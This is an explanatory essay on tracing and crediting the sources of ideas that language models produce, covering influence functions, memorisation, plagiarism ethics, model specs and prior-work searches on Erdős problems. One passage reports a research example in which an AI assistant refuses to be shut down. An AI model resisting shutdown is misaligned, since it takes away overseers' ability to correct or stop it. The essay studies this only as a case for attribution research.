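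Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a document z, they compute

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and f(θ) is the log-probability that the model gives the answer after the prompt. The gradient ∇f(θ) contains, for each weight, the rate at which that log-probability rises as the weight increases. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document z, which is high when the model predicts the document badly, and ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss.

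G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions on its training data are to changes in the weights. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would disturb those predictions a lot. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that ensures the inverse exists. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

For example, a model with two weights might have ∇f = (2, 1) and ∇L = (−1, −3), so raising either weight makes both the answer and the document more probable. If G + λI is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the influence is −(2 × (−1)/4 + 1 × (−3)/1) = 3.5. Without the matrix, it would be 5. The matrix reduces the first weight's contribution from 2 to 0.5 because other training data depend heavily on that weight. If there are a million training documents, one extra copy of this document should raise the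 log-probability of the answer by about 3.5 millionths.

### Approximations and cost

The classical formula uses the exact curvature of the training loss and assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Large models have no unique minimum, and developers stop training before reaching any minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace the exact curvature with G + λI. With this change, the result estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model slightly to fit the document better while keeping it close to its present state. Retraining from scratch could give a different result.

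G is also far too big to store, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices. It then corrects the scale along each of the resulting directions. They also counted only the weights of the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

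The gradients take more computation. Computing one for every training document costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat this for each answer. They tried two ways to reduce the cost. One was to pick 10,000 candidates by keyword overlap, but this tends to exclude the paraphrases that exact matching also misses. The other was to compress the gradients for hundreds of answers to fit in memory together, so that each document's gradient had to be computed only once for all of them. Even then, they could search only a fraction of the training data.

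*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) later introduced a related method, TrackStar, which scored all 365 million training examples (160 billion tokens) of an 8-billion-parameter model. OLMo's training data are nearly thirty times as large, and the computation required grows in proportion to the size of both the data and the model.

### What an influential document contains

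Influence functions can find documents that share an idea with an answer but few of its words. Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Tracing a paraphrased argument to its source requires this kind of match. But the influence was spread over many passages, so the top one was not the source of the answer in any ordinary sense.

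Until recently, researchers had not checked under controlled conditions whether the method finds the right documents in pretraining data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models in pairs, one of them on the whole training set. For the other, they removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. They then kept the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, because the first model's knowledge of those facts should depend on the removed sentences.

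The researchers compared three versions of influence functions. Sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact made up at most 35% of the top ten results in one collection of texts and 26% in Wikipedia. The methods did better with some points of grammar, reaching 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". When the researchers looked more closely at the Wikipedia results, they found that 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Some of these were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly partly because of how the researchers scaled the scores.

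Some of these results are correct. A model may learn which country Warsaw belongs to partly from sentences that never say so. But it would be wrong to credit those sentences for the fact, because they don't contain it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified sources could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Their models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

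Simple keyword search is sometimes better than training-data attribution methods at finding documents that state a fact. It beat one such method, TrackStar, in an earlier comparison, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the findings so far as conflicting, with the keyword search method BM25 ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others.

A more basic difficulty arises when many people have made the same point. Suppose a hundred letters to local newspapers all contained the Sunday argument and the model learned it from them. Removing any one letter would change almost nothing, so each would have little influence, although together they supplied the argument. An influence score can't measure how much credit a writer deserves, because a low score may mean either that the writer contributed nothing or that ninety-nine others wrote the same thing.

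### Memorised text

Exact matching is most useful when a model has memorised a text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that a model has memorised a text, in the technical sense, when training on it left a strong enough imprint on the weights for the model to reproduce it. They stress that one cannot generalise about how much models memorise. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers could extract about 32% of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only about 1% from the 8-billion-parameter version. They could extract less than 1% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *The Water Dancer* even from the larger model.

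Even if a model rarely copies on average, a developer cannot assume that a particular answer is free of copied wording. These tests measure only wording, so a model may have learned ideas from a book even if the book's figure is low.

A word-for-word reproduction is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can complete a passage exactly even after researchers have filtered matching word sequences out of its training data. Presumably, the model can learn the passage from slightly altered copies. If the chatbot recites the column, it very probably learned the words from some text, but that text may have been a reader's comment that quoted the column with a typing error.

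### When the training data are closed

Most chatbot users cannot do this tracing. Companies often conceal their training data, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) cites business goals and the fear of losing know-how as the reasons. Even apart from this secrecy, attribution is still largely unsolved, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026).

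Without the training data, outsiders can't build an index like OLMoTrace's. With an open-weight model, the letter-writer's technically minded friend could compute an influence score for a column they already suspected. But the score estimates what would happen if the model were trained on the column, so getting a score doesn't show that it was. The friend also couldn't rank the column against the real training documents.

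Some tests need only the model's output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives a model the opening of a passage, collects many continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real one. The friend could try this with the column's first lines. A close match would suggest that the model had seen the column or a copy, but a poor match would give little evidence about whether it had learned the argument. A literature or web search can find earlier work, but it can't show whether the model learned from it.

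A developer can trace an idea more easily once someone has found the earlier work. For Erdős problem 1089, Google DeepMind could search its training data for the title and distinctive phrases of the 1981 paper instead of trying to match the model's solution. A thorough search that found nothing would rule out direct copying from the paper, but finding the paper would not show that the model had used it. An influence score might make copying or rediscovery look more likely, but the errors in the controlled tests are too large for it to establish which happened.

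The table shows what each method could establish about the four possible histories of the Sunday argument. The last column applies to an outsider who has the model's output but not its weights or training data.

| Kind of case | Asking the model | Exact matching | Influence functions | Outsiders' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim wording | May name the author of a well-known text, but the name needs checking | Finds documents with the same wording, but not which copy the model learned from | May rank the source highly, but can give each of many copies a low score | Can suggest that the model saw a particular text, if the tester already has it |
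| Paraphrased specific idea | May name a person often linked with the idea | Usually misses the source | May find the source among related documents, but cannot establish that the idea came from it | Cannot establish a source |
| New combination of known ideas | Cannot establish that the combination is new | May find sources for phrases; finding no match does not show that the idea is new | May find documents about the parts, but cannot show that nobody combined them before | Cannot establish that the combination is new |
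| Rediscovery | Cannot establish that the model worked the idea out independently | Can show whether a known earlier work is in the training data, but not whether the model used it | A low score for the earlier work is weak evidence of independence | Cannot distinguish rediscovery from a paraphrase |

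## Deciding whether credit is owed and what honesty requires

The letter-writer will probably never learn where the Sunday argument came from. She still has to decide whether to send it to the council as it stands, and the chatbot has to answer when she asks whether it came up with the argument. Both decisions depend on what credit is for, because some reasons for giving it apply even when nobody can name the source.

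### Why people give credit

Fairness to authors is the most familiar reason for giving credit. Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in plagiarism: the plagiarist gains credit she hasn't earned, which can bring jobs and promotions, and the person whose work she used loses credit she is owed. A writer who doesn't know the source can avoid the first wrong by not claiming the idea, but she can't correct the second. For example, if a scholar appends all her prompts and the model's replies to her article, readers can see exactly what she contributed, but the person who first had the idea still goes unnamed.

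A citation also lets readers check a claim, and the source cited for this need not be where the model learned it. If the chatbot says that Sunday is the library's busiest day, the letter-writer needs visitor figures, and the library's own would be better than whatever web page the model learned from. The point about one day in seven needs no source, because councillors can do the sum themselves.

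Citations connect an idea to what other people have said about it. In an example imagined by Earp and colleagues, a critic finds a subtle error in an obscure 1975 paper three years after it appeared, and another writer later refines the idea to meet the criticism. If a model gives a scholar the 1975 idea without naming a source, she has no lead to that discussion and may repeat the mistake. The later refinement, or a textbook that mentions the dispute, would lead her to the criticism, so here too she doesn't need the exact text the model learned from.

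Finally, people give credit to avoid deceiving readers. A writer who knows nothing about the source can still avoid deceiving them by not saying or implying that the idea is new.

Not knowing the source therefore only prevents the model from giving a particular person the credit she is due. Searching for prior work is still worthwhile, even when nobody can establish what the model learned from, because it helps readers, keeps the debate connected, and may turn up the author.

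### The provenance problem

Earp and colleagues build their case on the researcher who passes on an insight from the 1975 paper, whose imaginary author they call Smith. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Using someone's distinctive ideas in one's own work without crediting her wrongs her, whatever one's intentions.
2. A language model can carry such ideas into a scholar's work, and the original paper can be part of the cause.
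3. The scholar has never seen the paper and the model may be unable to name it, so neither gives credit.
4. The original author can therefore suffer a wrong although nobody has acted in bad faith.

They describe the result as a "perpetratorless crime". The first step depends on seeing plagiarism as an injustice to a person more than as theft of property. Smith still has her idea, but other people no longer recognize it as hers.

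The strength of the second step depends on how Smith's article reached the model. If the scholar pasted it into the chat without reading it properly, the fault is mostly the scholar's. If a search tool fetched it, the link existed, and either the tool dropped it or the user ignored it. If the model drew on parametric memory, nobody involved can see any link.

For that last case, Earp and colleagues weaken their own example. A text as widespread as the Bible strongly influences what a model writes, and a well-known paper in a small field probably has some influence on output that repeats its main idea. One obscure article has much less influence, and a model might have produced Smith's idea even if she had never written her paper. So the authors who most need credit have the weakest grounds for claiming that a model took anything from them. A close match in optional details, like Schwartz's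 labels, would strengthen Smith's claim.

Earp and colleagues also argue that some of the blame disappears. They compare the model with a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot her, and passes on her idea in conversation. The colleague can take part of the blame, but a model is not a moral agent, so its share falls on no one. This argument excuses developers too easily, because they could do more to preserve sources in training, as experiments by Khalifa and colleagues showed. Earp and colleagues ask whether developers have a duty to improve attribution, but they don't answer beyond saying that the benefits could be considerable.

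### Automated plagiarism

Mossel argues more bluntly that reproducing someone's work without attribution is plagiarism by definition. Models often reproduce other people's proofs and ways of framing a problem, usually in new words, and generally cannot attribute them. Mossel calls this "automated plagiarism" because the missing credit results from how models generate text, whatever any researcher intended.

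Mossel exempts common knowledge, which nobody owns, and cases where a model names its sources correctly. It is unclear how often the charge applies outside these exceptions. Mossel's direct evidence concerns verbatim memorisation, and Mossel expects the same to hold for ideas. The uncredited translations of Schwartz's proof and the cases that Gupta and Pruthi confirmed make that expectation reasonable for research.

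Mossel goes further and expects to find automated plagiarism in much of the recent scientific literature. Studies show that many papers contain text written with language models, and Mossel infers that researchers also get ideas from them. This inference is weak because a chemist who has a model correct her English has not borrowed any ideas from it, and counts of AI-sounding text can't distinguish her from a colleague who asked for a hypothesis.

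Earp and colleagues say that the user in their example has not plagiarised in the conventional sense, although Smith may have suffered an injustice. Mossel considers this kind of case plagiarism, whether or not anyone is guilty.

### Does plagiarism need intent?

In *Automated plagiarism*, Martin (2026) compares a language model to a speechwriter who copies from another politician's speech. The politician who reads it out may not know about the copying, but the other politician's words still go uncredited. Many people would object that nobody can plagiarise by accident from a text they have never seen. Martin finds a related view reasonable, that only humans can plagiarise because a model has no purposes and merely follows instructions, but prefers the speechwriter comparison.

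Research rules define plagiarism without reference to intent. In its guidance on plagiarism of ideas, the US Office of Research Integrity quotes the federal government's 1999 definition: "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit". The Office also warns that even the most ethical authors can take ideas unconsciously, and gives the example of George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" shared musical elements with an earlier hit by The Chiffons.

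Harrison had presumably heard the earlier song, whereas the letter-writer has never read the librarian's blog. The objection is right that she isn't to blame, but that doesn't settle whether the librarian deserves credit. If a councillor writes back to say that the argument comes from a column in last month's paper, the letter-writer doesn't need to apologise, but she should name the columnist the next time she uses it.

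Negligence is also harder to rule out than it was. A researcher who had no idea that models reuse published arguments could repeat one in good conscience. Knowing this and choosing not to look for a source can be careless in work where careers depend on credit.

### Rediscovery, common property and human forgetfulness

If the chatbot worked out the Sunday argument from the facts in the question, it did not steal the argument from the 1974 letter that makes the same point. But scholars credit people for being first as well as for influencing later work. A mathematician who proves a theorem and then finds it in an old paper cites the paper, even though she learned nothing from it. She can truthfully write "Jones had already shown this" whether or not she got the idea from Jones. This helps with language models because a search can establish who published first, while almost nothing can establish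 what influenced a model. For Erdős problem 1089, the 1981 paper deserved a mention whether Aletheia had rediscovered the solution or absorbed it in training.

Much of what people say has no owner. Martin points out that nobody expects children to credit the inventors of language and counting, and that a biologist can write about evolution without citing Darwin. Earp and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is about where common knowledge stops. A model may be bad at identifying that boundary, because an argument that many people have retold without credit can look like common knowledge in its training text. That may be why ProofCouncil called recent results "standard".

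People also forget their sources. Martin cites studies from the 1980s that found citations captured only a small fraction of the influences on scientific papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes how a colleague can forget a conversation and then "independently" rediscover what he heard. Juhász compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data.

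The comparison is a good reason not to demand perfect attribution from models, since no person manages it, but the forgotten people may still deserve credit. The Office of Research Integrity describes how Alan Gilchrist, writing in *Scientific American* in 1979 about how people see shades of grey, credited a John Robinson with helping to develop one of the ideas. Robinson was a plumber whom Gilchrist knew from the town where he spent his summers. If a remark Robinson made in casual conversation deserves credit, a librarian's blog post does too. A forgetful colleague misleads a few people, but, as Earp and colleagues note, a widely used model can repeat the same omission for everyone who asks.

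### Putting public knowledge first

Juhász argues that mathematics exists to advance public knowledge and understanding. He objects to proposals to keep AI away from certain problems so that people can enjoy solving them. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but prefer to run the experiments themselves. He still treats the need for proper attribution as separate from complaints about competition, and says he is not excusing alleged failures of attribution by OpenAI.

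*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) asks readers to consider two identical mathematics papers, one by a human and one by an AI system. Their origin need not affect the knowledge they provide. Credit, on this account, ties that knowledge to prestige, influence and money.

Hadari and Koberda compare human with machine authorship, and their point does not extend to missing citations. A paper that names Smith leads readers to the error her critic found, while one that leaves her out does not. Attribution is part of what the public knows. Putting public knowledge first is a good reason to publish a correct result of unclear origin rather than suppress it, but it does not justify omitting a name that somebody has found.

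### Which ideas call for credit

By scholarly convention, a writer who doesn't know where an idea came from can still decide whether credit is owed by considering how specific the idea is and whether the audience would already know it. The table applies this test to writing in which credit matters, such as a research paper or a signed essay.

| What the model states | Example | Does anyone deserve credit? | If the source is unknown |
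|---|---|---|---|
| A standard fact | Most public libraries lend books free of charge | No | State it, and cite any reliable source if readers may doubt it |
| A specific recent argument | A columnist's comparison of what working and retired visitors lose on Sundays | Yes, even if the model has reworded it | Search for it, and leave the authorship open if the search fails |
| Distinctive wording | The columnist's own sentence about the working family and the pensioner | Yes, and the words need quotation marks | Search for the exact words, and rewrite the sentence if no author turns up |
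| A recombination | The columnist's comparison joined to a common complaint about opening hours | Yes for the specific part, no for the common part | Credit any part with a known author, and don't call the combination new without a search |

Rewriting a sentence changes only its wording, so if the argument is specific, its author still deserves credit. The third row also has an exception for famous words. Martin observes that a playwright can use "To be, or not to be" without mentioning Shakespeare, because the audience will recognise it.

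Short phrases are a borderline case. For example, Martin and Mossel both published papers in 2026 about "automated plagiarism". Anyone writing on the subject might combine those two ordinary words, so the shared phrase is no evidence that either took it from the other. But a later writer who uses the phrase for Mossel's argument, including the claim that misattribution is intrinsic to generation, should name Mossel.

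Martin counts it as plagiarism to copy a list of references from somebody else's paper without looking at the originals, and he thinks models usually do this when users ask for sources. He also thinks a model that gives no references plagiarises ideas, so on his account a model can hardly avoid plagiarising whether or not it gives references. This standard seems too strict, because a reader who receives a correct reference can go to the original and see who deserves the credit, which is most of what citation is for. The main danger of copying references unread is copying their mistakes.

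Whether credit is owed is a separate question from whether copyright is infringed. Copyright normally covers the expression of an idea and not the idea itself, as Martin explains, so a paraphrase may need a credit even if it infringes nobody's rights. The two questions overlap more for code. A standard sorting routine belongs in the first row of the table. A long function that matches one repository down to its variable names belongs in the third, and many open-source licences also require anyone who copies the code to keep the copyright notice. Rewriting the function may end the licence obligation, but if it contains an unusual algorithm, the inventor is still owed credit.

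### What silence implies

Whether an unattributed idea seems to be the writer's or speaker's own depends on the context. Martin notes that when someone mentions in everyday conversation having read online about a new therapy, nobody expects to hear who developed it. Politicians seldom credit the staff who write their speeches. But readers of a research paper take an argument without a citation to be either common knowledge or the authors' own work. So a paragraph that misled nobody in a chat window can mislead readers if it appears unchanged in a journal.

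Martin suggests separating intellectual work where credit matters, such as scientific papers, from work where it doesn't. AI could operate freely in the second kind, such as summarising search results or brainstorming. But ideas move between the two. A doctoral student who brainstorms with a chatbot in March may have forgotten which ideas came from it by the time she submits her thesis in September. So a model that can tell its text will be used in work where credit matters should raise the question of sources beforehand. When a user asks for help with a thesis chapter, the model is already writing for readers who will assume that unattributed ideas are the student's own.

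A true statement can also lead to a false claim of originality. Mossel describes a model that is careful not to call a result its own discovery. When the researcher asks whether the result is known, the model replies that it searched and found nothing, and the researcher then announces it as new. Nobody has lied, but readers now believe the result is new, which neither the model nor the researcher had grounds to believe. If the model can foresee this, honesty requires it to also tell the researcher how limited the search was and that the idea may have come from its training.

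The letter-writer's case is simpler. Her councillors care whether the argument is sound and won't take the letter as a claim to have invented it. The chatbot needs to mention the missing source only because she asked. Otherwise, it could give her the argument without comment.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have started to turn these considerations into rules. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It warns that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on. It therefore says that mathematicians who use these tools should look for and credit "the sources that made a new result possible". If they cannot attribute a result satisfactorily, they should say so in the publication.

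This answers the objection about intent well. A user who doesn't know the source is not to blame for what the model did, but she has a duty to search because she doesn't know it. The explicit statement keeps readers from assuming that an uncredited idea is original.

The Declaration does not specify how long to search or what makes an attribution satisfactory. It also calls for crediting work that made a result possible, but finding an earlier paper with the same idea shows only that the paper came first. The sensible reading is that an author who finds such a paper should cite it and claim no more about the connection than she knows.

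Under the Declaration, human authors alone are responsible for complete and accurate citations. That keeps someone answerable for every paper, but it gives the task to people who can't inspect the training data. Companies that collaborate with mathematicians should meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, which presumably include trying to find sources.

These rules are for research, and they would be excessive for the letter to the council. An hour's search is a small part of the work behind a theorem, but it might take longer than writing the letter. An essay in a national magazine is more like the theorem, because its readers will credit the writer with the ideas in it.

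### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, partly so that models could use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Instructions often don't address what a model should do with an idea it can't trace to a source.

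One of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

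A model that has no record of where an idea came from should not claim it or credit it to someone without evidence. If a user writes, "Since this argument is new, help me pitch it to a journal", the model should question whether the argument is new, because the user has given no support for that premise. Norms about credit differ between professions, so a model that follows them will attribute ideas more carefully in a research paper than in a letter to the council.

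The Spec's treatment of human agency supports the same conclusion. According to a passage from the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. The example is someone who might regret sending an angry email. A scholar might also regret publishing an argument that turned out to be Smith's, so the model should mention the risk and leave the decision to her.

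The principle of being truthful about uncertainty doesn't settle when a model should volunteer that it can't trace an idea, and readers would soon ignore a warning attached to every answer. It is also unclear whether the principle of care for the people affected extends to an author who may not exist and whom the model cannot identify. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples fail to teach what to do in difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

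The text is also a poor guide to what the letter-writer will hear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. For attribution, an emphasis on character suggests asking what an honest and considerate colleague would do. Over lunch, she would offer an argument against Sunday closing without saying where she got it. If she heard that you were about to publish it as your own, she would tell you that she might have read it somewhere. The comparison helps a model decide when to mention a possible source, but it helps less with what to say, since a colleague, unlike a model, can often tell whether she has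 met an argument before. It also doesn't settle whether she should spend an afternoon looking for the author.

A user may also want the credit left out. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on social norms as a default, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the principles that OpenAI places at user level. If the norms about credit are at that level, a user could tell ChatGPT to write an essay without naming anyone. The model could reasonably agree, since plenty of legitimate writing has no citations. A request to say that nobody had made the argument before would be different, because the model would have no grounds for that claim even with the user's permission.

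## Searching for prior work and estimating whether an idea is new

If the letter-writer wants to know whether anyone has made the Sunday argument before, the chatbot can search the web for her. If it finds nothing, the argument might be new, or the search might have missed an earlier version. Which is likelier depends on how common such arguments are and how good the search was. Mathematicians have gathered unusually good evidence on both points by checking AI-written solutions to the Erdős problems against earlier work.

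### What "open" meant on the Erdős website

According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom always found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He launched his website in 2023, mainly for his own use. By the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open.

One evening that month, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site and put Problem 339 into ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine other problems and partial results for some more. Their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems with partial results, while the magazine counts 11, perhaps including one for which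 they only corrected a misprint.

OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems. Many readers took this to mean that it had solved them, but "found a solution" can also mean finding one that someone else has already published. Bloom protested that GPT-5 had located papers he didn't know about.

Sawhney and Sellke say that, in practice, the site's "open" label means only that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. The label doesn't show how long anyone looked, or where.

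Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used AI agents to audit the status of each one. It still had to remove a question about groups after a second review because the literature already contained the answer.

### A search procedure and how it fails

A reasonable search involves restating the idea in different terminology, looking for its consequences and special cases, following citations, and keeping a record of the search. Each step would have helped with some Erdős problems but not others.

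Restating a question matters because two groups can study it under different names. In Problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points you need in d-dimensional space to guarantee at least n different distances between them. Other mathematicians had studied "s-distance sets", sets of points with at most s different distances. In the plane, the largest set with only one distance is the three corners of an equilateral triangle, so any four points must have at least two distances. In general, the answer to Erdős's question is one more than the size of the largest (n − 1)-distance set. Someone who searched only for his wording could easily miss all the papers on s-distance sets.

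Google DeepMind's Aletheia made this translation itself. A 1983 paper on s-distance sets, whose title ends in "II", appears repeatedly in its reasoning log, but Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that preceded it, which contains the offhand remark. Following the citation back would have led to the 1981 paper, but finding the remark would have required reading past the title and abstract.

A good restatement is no use if the search covers the wrong places. Problem 397 concerns the numbers C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. It asks whether two products of such numbers, with no number used twice, can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found an infinite family of solutions, which begins with

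C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

A combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, later produced the same family. The question then turned out to be essentially an old contest problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) identifies it as Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone on a contest forum had complained that it was too easy. No search of research journals could have found it.

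An earlier work may also imply the idea without stating it. Erdős Problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős had published with Donald Newman before he posed the problem, though he seems not to have noticed. When GPT-5.2 Pro produced a solution, people on social media briefly celebrated it as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI, until DeepMind's team pointed out that Aletheia had already found the theorem in the literature.

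In 1947, Marshall Hall published an example that disproves the conjecture in Problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. Searching for the conjecture would not have found Hall's paper, because the conjecture did not exist when he wrote it. A model that has just found a counterexample should therefore search for the counterexample as well as the conjecture. But an idea has too many consequences for anyone to search for them all. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people found all the remaining AI solutions years ago, perhaps as unstated special cases of more general theorems.

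Citations lead only to work that somebody has cited. For Problem 659, the DeepMind team found essentially the same construction in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, although he had not ruled out one of the arrangements of points that a full solution must exclude. For Problem 935, they missed a comment containing the same construction, which Wouter van Doorn had left on the page for Problem 367 less than two weeks before Aletheia's run began. They learned of it only when van Doorn saw their paper and told them. Showing a result to people who work on the subject can therefore uncover prior work that reading missed.

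Keeping a record of a search lets the next person judge it and extend it. A useful record for Problem 397 would have listed the journals and databases the searcher tried, the languages and queries they used, and the date. A reader could then have seen that contest archives were missing. The record should also list near misses, because a later reader may recognise that one of them settles the question. Records also go out of date. *OpenFrontiers* moved four of its open problems to another list because people or AI systems solved them in 2026.

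### A new theorem with a familiar proof

No one has found a prior solution to Problem 728, despite a serious search. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. To rule out easy answers, a and b must stay well below n. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, proved that there are infinitely many solutions in which a + b − n is roughly a chosen multiple of log n.

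The proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) first restates the problem by setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). With m = 3 and k = 1, for example, 4 divides 20. The restatement also matters for the search, because mathematicians have written a good deal about the divisors of C(2m, m), and a search for the original factorials would find little of it.

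A forum member, KoishiChan, searched the literature, and the mathematician Terence Tao found further papers. One was by Carl Pomerance, who had shown that for any fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost every m. The AI proof uses the same idea, that the digits of m behave as though they were random, but it lets k grow with m and handles a more complicated divisor. Tao wrote that, to the best of the group's knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although they had found similar results with similar proofs. After Sothanaphan circulated an early write-up, Pomerance extended his method to reach comparable results.

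The theorem therefore seems to be new, but its strategy is Pomerance's. Someone who asks whether the solution is new needs to know both, because a simple "yes" would deny Pomerance credit for the strategy, even though the theorem isn't in his papers.

### How often an apparently new solution is already known

Tao also set up a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counted its entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the page was no longer current.

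| Kind of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI worked largely alone, and nobody has identified comparable literature | 57 |
| AI worked largely alone, and somebody identified comparable literature afterwards | 24 |
| AI worked largely alone, building on literature already known to be relevant | 37 |
| People and AI worked together | 116 |
| AI helped to search the literature | 77 |

Somebody later found comparable literature for 24 of the 81 problems in the first two rows, or 30%.

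DeepMind's study of 700 problems gives a much higher figure. Aletheia returned possibly correct answers to 212 of them. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these answers and rejected 137 as fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 answered a version of the question that Erdős cannot have intended. Nine of the remaining 13 (69%) had earlier solutions. Aletheia had identified five of those in the literature, and people found the other four after Aletheia had solved the problems itself. The last four answers still seem new, though two of them solve only part of a problem.

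Jiang and colleagues report five new solutions and eight known ones from the same study, whereas Liu counts four new ones. The counts differ because the study's first version listed Problem 935 as new, and the team reclassified it after van Doorn pointed out his comment. The team had once counted as many as nine new solutions. Feng and colleagues attribute every drop to problems in sorting out the literature rather than to mathematical errors, and they found sorting out the literature harder than checking the proofs.

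The 30% and 69% figures differ mostly because the two sources count different things. The register would list Aletheia's five literature finds as literature searches, and without them DeepMind's share falls to four of eight, or 50%. If we instead add the register's 77 literature searches to its 24 rediscoveries, we get 101 of 158, or 64%. This comparison is rough because one problem can appear in several rows and some searches found only related work.

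The register probably also contains undetected rediscoveries. It doesn't record how hard anyone searched for prior work on each entry, and a solution that looked new in June stays in the first row even if somebody found a predecessor in August. Jiang and colleagues add that it includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, and omits the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve. So neither 57 successes nor DeepMind's 13 out of 700 measures how good AI is at solving open problems.

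### The chance that an idea is known when a search finds nothing

Let p be the chance, before any search, that an idea is already known. Let s be the chance that the search finds the earlier work if it exists. Assume that the search never mistakes an unrelated work for a match.

The search can come back empty in two ways. Either the idea is known and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or the idea is new, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that the idea is known after the search finds nothing is the first of these divided by their sum:

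p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

For example, suppose that 90 of 130 solutions like the ones DeepMind checked are already known, in line with its nine in 13. A search that finds 80% of earlier solutions will find 72 of these and miss 18. It will also find nothing for the 40 new ones. So it finds nothing in 58 cases, and in 18 of those, or 31%, the solution is already known. That share falls to 24% with the study's first count of eight in 13, which a single comment on a web page changed to nine.

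The 80% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many earlier solutions such searches find. The table shows what happens with other values.

| Chance the idea is known before searching (p) | Search finds 20% of earlier work | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the register's rate) | 26% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% (DeepMind's rate without the literature finds) | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
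| 69% (DeepMind's full rate) | 64% | 53% | 31% | 10% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 79% | 49% |

With only 13 problems, sampling error alone gives the 69% a range of roughly 42% to 87%, and the 31% a range of about 13% to 57%.

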